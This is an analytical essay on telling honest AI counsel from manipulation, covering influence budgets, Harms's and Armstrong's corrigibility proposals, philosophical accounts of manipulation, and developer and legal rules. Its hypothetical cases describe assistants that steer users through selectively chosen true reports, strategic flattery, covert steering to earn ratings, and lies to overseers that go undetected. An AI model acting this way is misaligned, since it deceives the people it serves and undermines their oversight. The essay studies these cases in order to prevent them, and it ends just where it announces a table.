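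Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to restrict how fast preferences move, but the formula restricts how far they are from the baseline at any moment. A slower course that raised the student's liking by half a point a week would reach the same level after twelve weeks and still break the original cap. It would also use 39 points of budget instead of 21, because every week in which her tastes differ from the baseline adds to the total. A watch craze that raised someone's liking to 6 for three weeks and then vanished would use exactly 12 points and pass, even if they spent their savings during it. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes more, and Elster thought these were more likely to come from learning.

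Changing the baseline to a human tutor, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for educational systems, can bring the course within the limits. If the tutor would also have raised the student's liking by a point a week, the gap is zero and the course uses no budget. But an assistant that left her alone would now have the gaps in the table, and would break the limits by failing to teach her. An assistant that taught much better than the tutor could also break them. The developer also has to decide that a tutor is the right baseline for quartets but a salesman is the wrong one for watches, and so has to judge which preference shifts are acceptable, which the budget was supposed to determine.

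The formula compares expected preferences, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, and a developer who averaged over everyone might find no change. The budget therefore has to apply to each person separately, using estimates that are much less certain than those for a group.

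### Limits on content and limits set by users

Some later designs penalise specific harms instead of change in general. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) balances clicks against the consumption of harmful content, while allowing for the way recommendations change users' interests. It looks for the policy that works best once those interests have settled. In a partly simulated test that started from real film data, its policies did better than the alternatives at getting clicks and reducing harm together. This approach could allow the music course and block the adverts, provided someone had labelled the adverts harmful. As Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023, any such judgement involves a debate about values.

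Users can also limit their own drift. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original opinions. Users who keep clicking at a steady rate end up with an opinion partway between their own and the recommended one, while those who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion but no longer get anything from the platform. Users can also choose how much drift to tolerate and click less as they approach that limit, which can keep some of the benefit. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) extends the model to social networks and finds that adjusting one's clicking in this way limits drift better than a fixed rule when everyone else is passive.

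These models assume that people know their original opinion and can tell how far they have moved from it, but the user who has come to love watches may see no drift to resist. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They add that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of these wishes, and that it may be wrong to respect others.

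An assistant could similarly ask the eighteen-year-old how far she would let it change her tastes in different areas. She might set a large budget for music and none for watches, which would separate the two cases without the developer having to judge them. But the music budget would limit only how far her tastes moved, so honest teaching and false flattery would count the same.

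## Why honest information defeats simple rules

A rule that treats honest teaching and flattery alike fails whenever someone needs to hear something that will change their mind. Suppose Ruth plans to give most of her savings to an orphanage and asks her assistant to arrange the transfer. The assistant discovers that the orphanage pays agents to collect children whose parents are alive and could keep them with a little help. If the assistant tells her, she will drop the plan. She may also stop wanting to support orphanages at all and begin to care more about keeping families together.

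Almost anyone would want the assistant to tell her, but not to go on and steer her savings to whichever charity it favoured. A rule about influence has to allow the warning and prevent the steering. Each of the simple candidates either forbids the warning in some form or fails to prevent the steering.

### Never change what the overseer wants

The bluntest rule forbids the assistant to change Ruth's preferences. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses a stopgap close to this, proposed by Max Harms, who works on AI systems that accept correction. Harms could find no formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation, so he suggested penalising an AI for both. A reasonable argument for this is that people can still learn from books and friends if their assistant teaches them nothing, but if it reshapes their values, nobody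 may be left who would object. Harms admitted, however, that the penalty would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

Under this rule the assistant says nothing and sends the money. But Ruth may ask whether anything is wrong with the orphanage. An honest answer will change what she wants, and refusing to answer will make her suspicious, which may change it too. The rule, though meant to prevent manipulation, would then favour lying to her that everything is fine, because that reply is the most likely to leave her preferences unchanged.

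### Score the warning by her present preferences

The pre-action standard lets Ruth change as long as the earlier Ruth approves. But the earlier Ruth has her heart set on the orphanage, so she might give the transfer 9 out of 10 and give 2 to a conversation that ends with her keeping the money. An assistant trained on those ratings would make the transfer.

A defender of the standard can say that these ratings rest on a false belief, and that Ruth should rate the warning knowing what it contains. Judged by her existing wish to help children, the warning is excellent. Combining later facts with earlier wants works for televisions and medicines, and it works here too if helping children is all Ruth wants. But suppose she also wants to repay a place that was kind to her at twenty. She has never had to decide how to weigh that against the news. Asking her would require telling her the news, which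 would already be warning her. A model could predict her answer, as Christiano's Arthur predicts Hugh's, but the imagined Ruth who gives it has absorbed the news and may have changed her values along with her beliefs.

### Change beliefs but not values

Byrnes objected to Harms's stopgap because even plainly true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he was concerned only with what people want for its own sake. His AI could tell someone that the store is closed, and they would stop wanting to go there. But it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Harms also described taking a detour on his drive home after learning that an accident had closed the road, which changed his plan but not his values. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection.

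The distinction is clear enough for a driver, and if Ruth wants only that children do well, news about the agents is like news about the road. But explaining the problem properly might mean describing what happens to a four-year-old whom an agent has taken from her mother. Even if every sentence were true, the description might make Ruth care about families in a way she never had before. Under Harms's rule, the assistant would state the bare fact and leave out the description, though a good friend might think Ruth most needed to hear it. The stories about pigs raise the same difficulty, because a listener who had never thought about how farmers keep pigs would learn something about the world while coming to care more.

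People also don't separate their ultimate values from their other wants. Ruth says she wants to support the orphanage, but she may not know whether she wants this for its own sake or as a way to help children. If an assistant had to protect the first kind of want but could freely change the second, it would have to decide which kind hers is, a question she has never considered.

The rule is too weak as well as too strict. An assistant could leave all of Ruth's values unchanged and still get her to do almost anything by choosing what she believes.

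### Say only true things

Requiring honesty seems a natural way to stop that, because other people can check an assistant's statements one at a time. The requirement would have stopped the shopping chatbot from promising an 8K television when it didn't know the resolution.

But a person can mislead with the truth. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) considers what it would take for an AI to be corrigible, which he describes roughly as helping users and keeping them in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to go through them all, so the valet can skew the will without showing him anything false, by putting a few good or bad photographs of one grandnephew on top.

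A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Having dropped the orphanage, Ruth considers a fund that pays poor families to keep their children at home, and wants to know whether the payments work. She starts at 50%. There are ten reports on the question, all true and independent of one another. Five favour the claim that the payments work, and each of these is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. The other five count against it equally strongly, with a ratio of 1/2. Multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 1 by the ratio for each report she reads gives:

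All ten reports: 1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, a probability of 1/2.

The favourable five alone: 1 × 2⁵ = 32, a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

The unfavourable five alone: 1 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

The assistant can bring Ruth to any of eleven levels of confidence, from 3% to 97%, by choosing how many reports of each kind to pass on. Everything she reads is true, and she reasons correctly from it.

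She wrongly assumes that the selection is fair. If she knew that there were ten reports and that the assistant had passed on every favourable one, she could work out that the other five were unfavourable and stay at 50%. People allow for this kind of selection when they listen to a salesman, but they may not when they listen to an assistant that has been right about trains and recipes for months. This is one reason to hold assistants to a higher standard. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

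A stricter standard would require the assistant to select fairly as well as speak truthfully. It can hand over all the reports if there are ten, but it has to choose if there are ten thousand, and what makes a sample fair depends on what the reader cares about. Armstrong suggests that the valet ask the billionaire for his criteria and pick a representative set of photographs that bear on them. In a harder version, the billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews are kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him, or should count flattery anyway if the coaxing fails. In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. The valet could serve the present man, the man of thirty years ago, or the man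 the billionaire imagines he used to be, and a fair selection for one of them would be slanted for another.

### Ask first

The assistant could ask for Ruth's consent before it influences her. It might say it has learned something about the orphanage that could change her mind, and ask whether she wants to hear it. This is considerate, but asking already gives her most of the warning. Nobody would ask this about a sound charity, so Ruth will have doubts even if she says no. Her answer will also depend on whether the assistant describes what it learned as "a serious problem" or "some concerns".

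It would be better to get permission before a particular case comes up. When Ruth first sets up the assistant, she could tell it to always report serious flaws in her plans, which would cover the orphanage case well.

General permission helps less in Armstrong's next example, where the billionaire has only vague ideas about charity and asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could focus on administrative costs, appeal to the man's emotions, or interest him in health, animals or economic development. All of these fit the billionaire's half-formed values, but each would shape them differently. He permitted all of them when he agreed to be taught.

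Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, thought that almost any of these lessons would be acceptable if the teacher had no ulterior motive. An AI could stress administrative costs because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal, but not because this would make it easier for the AI to compare charities. Ideally, it would tell him all the ways it could convince him and ask which he endorsed. That is an improvement, though someone still has to decide how to describe the options.

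Christiano, also replying to Armstrong, suggested questioning the AI about its aims. If asked whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. So if the AI told him, when asked, that it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and it would. The AI could avoid this only by lying, and it would then have to keep its lies consistent under further questions. Armstrong answered that an AI with something to gain could mislead Christiano with accurate replies. If asked what he was trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will.

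Wei Dai, another commenter, described a case in which the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. It tells Christiano that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably value X, which he currently doesn't. It offers to set out the most important arguments for and against X so that he can decide for himself. However, its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and too little to others. It also tries to make the arguments easy to follow, which happens to make them very convincing. Christiano could ask as many questions as he liked, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of something wrong.

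This is worse than the case of the ten reports, where an outsider could find the five that the assistant left out. Here, the AI has asked permission, told the truth and covered both sides, but it misjudges which arguments matter. Christiano would be relying on the AI for that judgment because it knew more than he did.

People can also agree to an aim without agreeing to the means. In an online discussion of whether a well-meaning superintelligence could lead people astray like a charismatic messiah, one participant imagined asking an AI for help staying alive. The AI converts the user to a religion, because a church will provide a support group and improve the user's chances of survival. The AI's overseers allow it because they regard religious instruction as education, or wrongly think that the user does. Nobody has lied or intended harm, and the convert will probably be grateful.

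Another participant thought that an AI that gives people the education they ask for hasn't failed, even if the education turns out badly. But this user had asked for help surviving and never mentioned religion. When reminded of that, the participant agreed that an AI asked to keep someone safe must not take control of their mind, but was unsure how to classify the conversion and wondered whether the whole idea was ill-defined.

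### Compare with silence

The inaction baseline measures the assistant's influence against what Ruth would have wanted had it said nothing. This gives a definite answer without any theory of good values, and it is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. For someone who relies on an assistant, however, its silence carries information. Suppose one in five of Ruth's plans has a serious flaw, and her assistant normally catches and reports nine out of ten of them. When it says nothing about the orphanage, the chance of a flaw, as far as she can tell, falls from 20% to

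(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

Ruth sends the money with more confidence than if she had never had an assistant. The designer could instead use a world without the assistant as the baseline, but there she might have asked a friend, who might have told her about the agents.

Like an influence budget, the rule penalises good teaching as well as sales pitches. It can also stop an assistant from protecting people. One reader of Harms's proposal pointed out that if a con man would have changed someone's values while the AI did nothing, the AI has to let him. Harms agreed, and added that in the extreme the AI might manipulate people on the con man's behalf, to give them the values they would have had if it had done nothing. His partial fix is to imagine the AI freezing briefly, such as for a minute, instead of permanently. It could then help Ruth keep the con man away if she asked,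 because her values would be much the same whether or not it froze for that minute. The rule would still penalise a warning that changed her values immediately.

### Judge by where the person should end up

If silence is the wrong comparison, the designer might compare Ruth's views with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, an option Byrnes considers. Pushing her towards those conclusions would be counsel, and pushing her away from them would be manipulation. This standard handles the orphanage case easily, since she would have found out about the agents eventually. But Byrnes isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, that people would like the result, or that someone with infinite time to think would stay sane. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to care about anything so abstract.

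Armstrong reached a similar standard by a different argument. He thought an AI could probably learn to recognise crude methods, such as threats, tricks, emotional abuse and slanted information. But if it could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle and enjoyable conversation, banning the crude methods would achieve nothing. The only thing left to judge would be how the person's resulting beliefs and values compare with what they should have been. To make that comparison, the AI would have to do nearly all the work of establishing human values, and he asked why we wouldn't then have it pursue those values directly.

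The argument depends heavily on that hour of conversation. An assistant that can convince only some people of some things has fewer ways to get around a ban on threats and slanted information, so the ban would prevent a good deal of harm. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong still recommends several of the weaker measures as training wheels for AI advisers, including accurate answers and removing the AI's motive to manipulate. He concedes that, at best, such measures would turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk instead of the pursuit of some goal.

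### Whether counsel and manipulation differ at all

Byrnes suspects that these rules fail because they depend on a distinction that doesn't exist in the form people imagine. On his account, people imagine that their actions begin with their own wants and that nothing earlier caused those wants. They feel manipulated when they trace an action back and arrive at someone else's wants. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, you feel that Bob pressed it through you. But every want has earlier causes, such as upbringing, friends, and the hormone an empty stomach releases. Ruth's love of the orphanage had causes long before she had an assistant, so tracing her choice back will never lead to a want that was purely her own.

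People also call influence "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad. Byrnes notes that Dale Carnegie's bestseller is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He adds that people should judge the influence before it affects them, because a brainwashed person will be happy about having been brainwashed.

He thinks both points will matter more as AI improves. The better a system predicts how people will respond to what it says, the less it will need the idea that their choices begin with them. And if it has a goal of its own besides avoiding manipulation, it may come to treat its influence as helpful advice, as ambitious people do. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could gradually shift human norms in favour of paperclips this way.

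Byrnes considers the objection that many useful ideas rest on a confused picture. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, so his intuitive sense of its distance is wrong, yet he could still work at NASA. He replies that an engineer there would plan a flight using physics and ignore the intuition. A capable AI planning how to deal with people might likewise use its accurate model of them and ignore the folk idea of manipulation. This worry applies to an AI that already has aims people wouldn't share. Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns much as a brain does. He declines to comment on language models and presents his conclusion as a current guess.

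We can also describe deception without mentioning free will. One of his readers suggested that an agent deceives someone if it tells them falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, and they then act on those beliefs in a way that serves the agent. Passing on only the five favourable reports would count as deception if the assistant wanted the fund to have Ruth's money. Wei Dai's honest AI would not be deceiving anyone, since it shares everything it thinks important.

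Byrnes is most sympathetic to the proposal that an AI should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. He rejects it because he wants AI to explain new and difficult ideas, and he doubts it can do so without caring whether people understand. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach, which means trying to change the listener's beliefs. Because beliefs and wants are entangled, the explainer is also trying to change what the listener wants.

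One reply is that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, and be indifferent to the conclusion they draw. This fits Ruth's case well. Her assistant would make sure she understood what the agents do, and would try again if she had misread a report. If she understood it all and still wanted to give to the orphanage, it would make the transfer. This standard seems workable for an assistant that judges relevance well, but the AI in Wei Dai's case already meets it.

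### A rough sense of being in control

Christiano doubts that anyone needs an exact definition. He has argued that a person's ordinary, vague sense of being informed and in control may be enough, even for overseeing systems far more capable than people. His example is a helper who breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. The helper can tell you, clean up without mentioning it, try feebly to hide the damage, or replace the vase with an identical one and cover this up with elaborate lies. You would rate each of the first three worse than the one before, but you would rate the replacement best of all because you would never notice it.

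Honest behaviour and successful deception can therefore both earn high ratings, but the behaviour in between earns low ones. If that gap is wide, it hardly matters exactly where in it we draw the line. People notice when they lose a little information or control, and they try to get it back. If an assistant began hiding things from Ruth, its first attempts would probably be clumsy, and she would give those low ratings. Christiano admits that he can't define the gap mathematically and calls his view a best guess.

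This is a good answer to demands for a complete list of forbidden tricks, but a weaker one where influence comes in small degrees. An argument for X can be slightly more persuasive than it should be, then a little more so, without Christiano ever catching the AI in a lie or feeling less in control. One participant in that discussion asked whether the two kinds of behaviour might stop being separate once an AI could argue about philosophy, the situation Wei Dai described.

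In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked Christiano whose control he meant. If the AI answers to the original user, nothing corrects it after it has honestly talked that user into a mistake, because the user now agrees with the mistake. If it answers to the current user, the AI can change the standard it is supposed to meet. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values in the way they wanted, so that they would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He did not expect any AI to rule out moral error.

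Wei Dai replied that small mistakes about how people want their values to change could snowball. Many users also have little idea how they want to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely decide how they do. Christiano agreed that these were open questions, but thought them less urgent than getting an AI to try to help at all. He also found it plausible that new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had changed people's values more over the past few centuries, without their endorsement, than AI would. Even if he is right about the size of the effect, an AI differs from compulsory schooling in being trained on the approval of the people whose values it may change.

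### Changes of mind endorsed in advance

Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, starts from the changes of mind that people would trust before they happen. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should trust their own future opinions. If *p* is the probability you will later give to a claim *H*, then your probability now should satisfy

P(*H* | you will later give *H* the probability *p*) = *p*.

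Suppose Ruth has read only the five favourable reports and is 97% sure that the payments work. If she learns that reading the other five will bring her down to 50%, she has good reason to adopt 50% now. But if she had read nothing yet, and learned that five reports chosen by someone who wants her money would bring her to 97%, she would have no good reason to adopt 97%. Demski gives other exceptions to van Fraassen's principle, such as the opinions people form when drunk or exhausted, and their future memories of yesterday's lunch. He calls reasoning that people ought to trust "legitimate".

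For an AI, this would mean training it to discount feedback it obtained by manipulating people. An AI that trusted all its future beliefs could manipulate its overseers into approving of the manipulation, then treat their approval as evidence that it had been right. Under Demski's proposal, approval from the user who has watched the advert would count for little.

The AI would still need to know which changes of mind are legitimate. Demski warns against having it search for whatever people would endorse most strongly, because the search would probably find a flaw in their judgment. He lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, such as considering several hypotheses, surviving attempts at disproof, and not aiming at a conclusion chosen beforehand. He doesn't expect a simple theory to cover them all, so he proposes that people and AI systems keep improving their understanding of legitimacy together.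 This is safe only if an early, imperfect understanding leads to better ones, and he acknowledges that an AI that had learned to avoid many kinds of manipulation but not all could still be catastrophic.

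## Judging influence by how it works

Demski's proposal to discount approval that an AI won by manipulation requires a way to recognise manipulation. One approach is to look at how the earlier version of a person became the later one, rather than ask which version is right.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann describes two people who come to love jazz. Daniel has slept through parts of a concert but suspects the music has a value he can't yet hear, so he listens closely for several weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both go from not caring for jazz to loving it, so comparing their tastes before and after can't distinguish the two cases. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent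 legitimate ones.

A test of this kind could allow the music course and rule out the watch adverts without ranking quartets above watches. Influence can also fail the test even if both selves would welcome it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has upheld her own decision and she may well thank him, but it still seems he should have used an honest method if he could find one.

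### Four accounts of manipulation

The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. It also discusses a newer view based on indifference to the target's reasons. Each has counterexamples.

A subliminal message that made people buy a drink would clearly bypass their reason, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it first, so some philosophers use a looser definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This idea remains common in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, treats manipulation as most dangerous when people don't fully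 realise how or why their judgment is changing.

However, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk gives another counterexample, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies and the buyers respond to it even though they know exactly why it is there. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then include the graphic pictures that helped Ted quit smoking, which few people would call manipulation.

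Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or an excessive interest in something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, and so does the valet who puts a few bad photographs of one grandnephew on top of the pile. But if Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants, and he means it, she needn't believe anything false. The definition also fits software poorly. Klenk describes automated tests that try several versions of a web page and adopt whichever sells most. The chosen version may be misleading even though nobody meant to trick anyone.

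Irving's threat fits the pressure account better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor's pressure falls short of coercion. Iago, though, puts no such pressure on Othello, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

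Klenk objects to the obvious fix, which is to count bypassing, trickery and pressure all as manipulation. He argues that such a list keeps the mistakes of each item on it, and that a remedy for one may not work for another. A disclaimer can reveal hidden influence but doesn't stop nagging. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, because influence ranges gradually from clearly manipulative to clearly not manipulative. He also thinks that much manipulation is harmless, such as easing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well.

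Klenk's own proposal is the indifference view, which he sets out briefly in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024). On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen to show people reasons. He takes an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. She would drop the arguments if something else worked better. The view also applies to a video recommender that picks whatever keeps people watching, whether or not anyone intended to mislead them.

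The indifference view also seems to count too much as manipulation. People usually wear a suit to a job interview because it makes a good impression, and Klenk himself doesn't regard this as manipulation. He could reply that the suit gives the employer a reason, since it shows that the applicant takes the job seriously. But then he needs a fuller account of what it means to reveal a reason, which he agrees the view still lacks.

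### From definitions to tests of AI systems

El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) studied the mechanisms by which AI systems influence people, such as building trust, imitating a person, tailoring messages to individuals, deceiving users and changing the options they see. They distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. A developer can look for these mechanisms before releasing a system, without waiting to see whom it harms.

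In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this work. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their ability to reason. They call any attempt at manipulation a "process harm", even if it fails, and say an "outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that harms them. They therefore count manipulative cues in a model's messages separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Those changes can't identify manipulation by themselves, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

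It is unclear what "deliberately" means for a language model. Saying that AI systems can't manipulate anyone because they have no intentions would excuse a system that had learned every trick a human manipulator uses. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) considered four possible criteria for manipulation: an incentive to change someone, intent to do so, covertness, and harm to the person. They proposed calling a system manipulative if it behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", the definition can be applied without settling whether the system has a mind. An assistant that openly nagged its user wouldn't count as manipulative, because nagging isn't covert. One that secretly steered its user towards the watch advert to earn better ratings would count, even if the user was delighted, because the definition doesn't require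 harm.

The wording of a message often doesn't show whether it is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a fair complaint. A program that searches text for manipulative phrases would need a lot of information about the speaker, the listener and the occasion. Human raters may not do much better, since people have a poor record of spotting manipulation and often disagree with philosophers about what it is.

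Researchers still have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some evaluations don't separate it from other persuasion. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) takes a significant shift in opinion as a sign of successful persuasion or manipulation. By that measure, an assistant that told Ruth about the orphanage's agents would look as dangerous as a con man who changed her mind by the same amount.

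*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) instead defines manipulation partly by whose interests it serves. It counts influence as manipulative if it exploits how a person thinks or feels, mainly to serve the system's or designer's aims over the user's "reflective interests". This definition would distinguish Ruth's assistant from the con man. But it again raises the question of whether to ask the earlier or the later self, because a convert who thinks carefully about their interests may now include watches among them.

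### Asking people about the method

Another approach is to let people judge the way they are changed. Carroll and colleagues' framework left out preferences about this, but people clearly have them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wants about one's own wants "second-order desires". For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it.

Someone can also welcome a new desire but reject a particular way of acquiring it. Max Harms, who proposed penalising AI for changing people's values, imagines wanting on Monday to become someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday. He doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to achieve this. An AI that considered only the result he wanted might do so anyway. Harms thinks the AI should follow his instructions instead, even if his distrust is unjustified.

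This suggests a two-part test: whether the earlier self would approve of being changed in this way, and whether the later self would still approve after learning how it happened. Satisfaction with the result is not enough to pass the second part. The user who loves watches might be angry to learn that their assistant had picked the advert because converted users give higher ratings. Or they might not mind, because they are happy and see no reason to complain.

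The influence may also have shaped the later self's view of the method. Klenk imagines an AI that changes what its users regard as manipulation, so that they come to see covert influence as legitimate persuasion. If the developer then explained exactly what the AI had done, the users would approve. Klenk thinks that designers shouldn't revise their whole theory of manipulation to match the users' new views.

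The first part of the test avoids this problem if the developer asks early enough. Asking about a particular warning can give the warning away, as Ruth's case showed, but a user can approve or reject whole kinds of influence in advance. The eighteen-year-old could accept arguments, teachers and recordings, and refuse messages that exploit her moods. But she can't list methods nobody has thought of yet, and a method she accepted could still affect her in ways she didn't expect.

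Ammann's criterion for legitimate change deals with some of this, because it also applies while the change is under way. Under this criterion, legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, but the cult's methods steadily weakened Elsa's ability to leave, even if she chose to attend the first few meetings.

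Ammann thinks the third case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Finley didn't set out to change, the platform was probably serving its owner's commercial interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa. The watch advert seems closer to Elsa's case if a single viewing is enough to change the user's mind, because the user has no chance to reconsider partway through.

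A reader objected that people can sensibly accept changes they won't be able to stop. For example, someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if they can't stop in the middle. Ammann saw the appeal of this but was wary of relying on what a person's ideal future self would accept, since there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would say. Ammann conceded that the criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out, but would rather miss such benefits than risk much worse changes.

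### Trying to define a free choice

Harms tried to express part of this idea in mathematics. He wanted an AI that helps its principal (the person it answers to) "freely" correct its mistakes, meaning that nothing external should constrain the principal, manipulate their values or control their thinking so as to rule out some outcomes. He began by measuring how much power people's actions give them over what happens.

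Let *v* be what a person values, *v′* a set of values drawn at random, and *a*(*v*) the action that someone with values *v* would take. Let *d*(*v′*, *a*) be the outcome when someone with values *v′* takes action *a*. Then, averaging over the possibilities,

Power = E[*v*(*d*(*v′*, *a*(*v*)))] − E[*v*(*d*(*v′*, *a*(*v′*)))].

Both terms score the outcome by *v*. In the first, the person's action reflects *v*, but everything else about them reflects *v′*. In the second, the action reflects *v′* too. The difference between the terms measures how much it matters that the person acts on *v* rather than *v′*.

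Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, the first term is

0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70.

The second term is 13.3, the average value of the three foods, so her power is about 57. If the servants bring the right dish only 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, her power falls to about 31.

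Now suppose the servants ignore the queen's orders and read her tastes from her face. She gets pizza every time, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. Satisfaction scores miss this lack of control because she is perfectly satisfied.

The formula doesn't stop an AI from changing the queen's tastes, so Harms added his penalty for changing people's values. That penalty has the same problems as every comparison with inaction. He later found a worse mistake. An AI can also increase the difference by making the second term smaller, and in that term the person's action always matches their values. The servants could therefore raise the score by obeying the queen when her order didn't match her face and bringing something horrible when it did, which in real life would be nearly always.

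Harms withdrew the formula and now offers it only as a cautionary example. He would teach an AI what manipulation is by starting with a narrow set of familiar tasks, where people can try to list every form manipulation might take, and training the AI to be passive outside those tasks. This would delay harder cases, such as teaching philosophy, until developers understood the easier ones.

### Rules for developers

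Developers and lawmakers have had to write rules without an agreed definition. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong.

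Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. The disclosure test depends on judgment. It should catch an assistant that knows it is hiding something, but would probably miss one that sincerely mistakes its influence for good advice. Byrnes expects this mistake from an AI with goals of its own.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the forms this can take. Selective emphasis would include giving Ruth only the five favourable reports to win her money for a fund the assistant preferred. The spec also has a separate rule against flattering users, which matters because a model can learn to flatter without having an agenda.

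The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher bar. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
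- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it meant well. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for example because it learned to game human feedback. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

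Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think testing before release must also look at the process, partly because a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe at that stage. The Act also concerns decisions, so it may not cover a gradual change in someone's tastes that never leads to an identifiable harmful choice.

### A candid warning and true flattery

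These tests give different results in Ruth's case. Her assistant first warns her about the orphanage's agents. Later, when she is considering the fund for poor families, it tells her that she is unusually generous, that few donors would have given up a cherished plan because of the evidence, and that her past gifts have helped many people. All of this is true, but the assistant says it because praise leads users to donate sooner, and Ruth gives the money without reading the reports.

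The table compares Klenk's indifference view, the two-part test of whether Ruth would accept the method before and after, and Article 5(1)(a).

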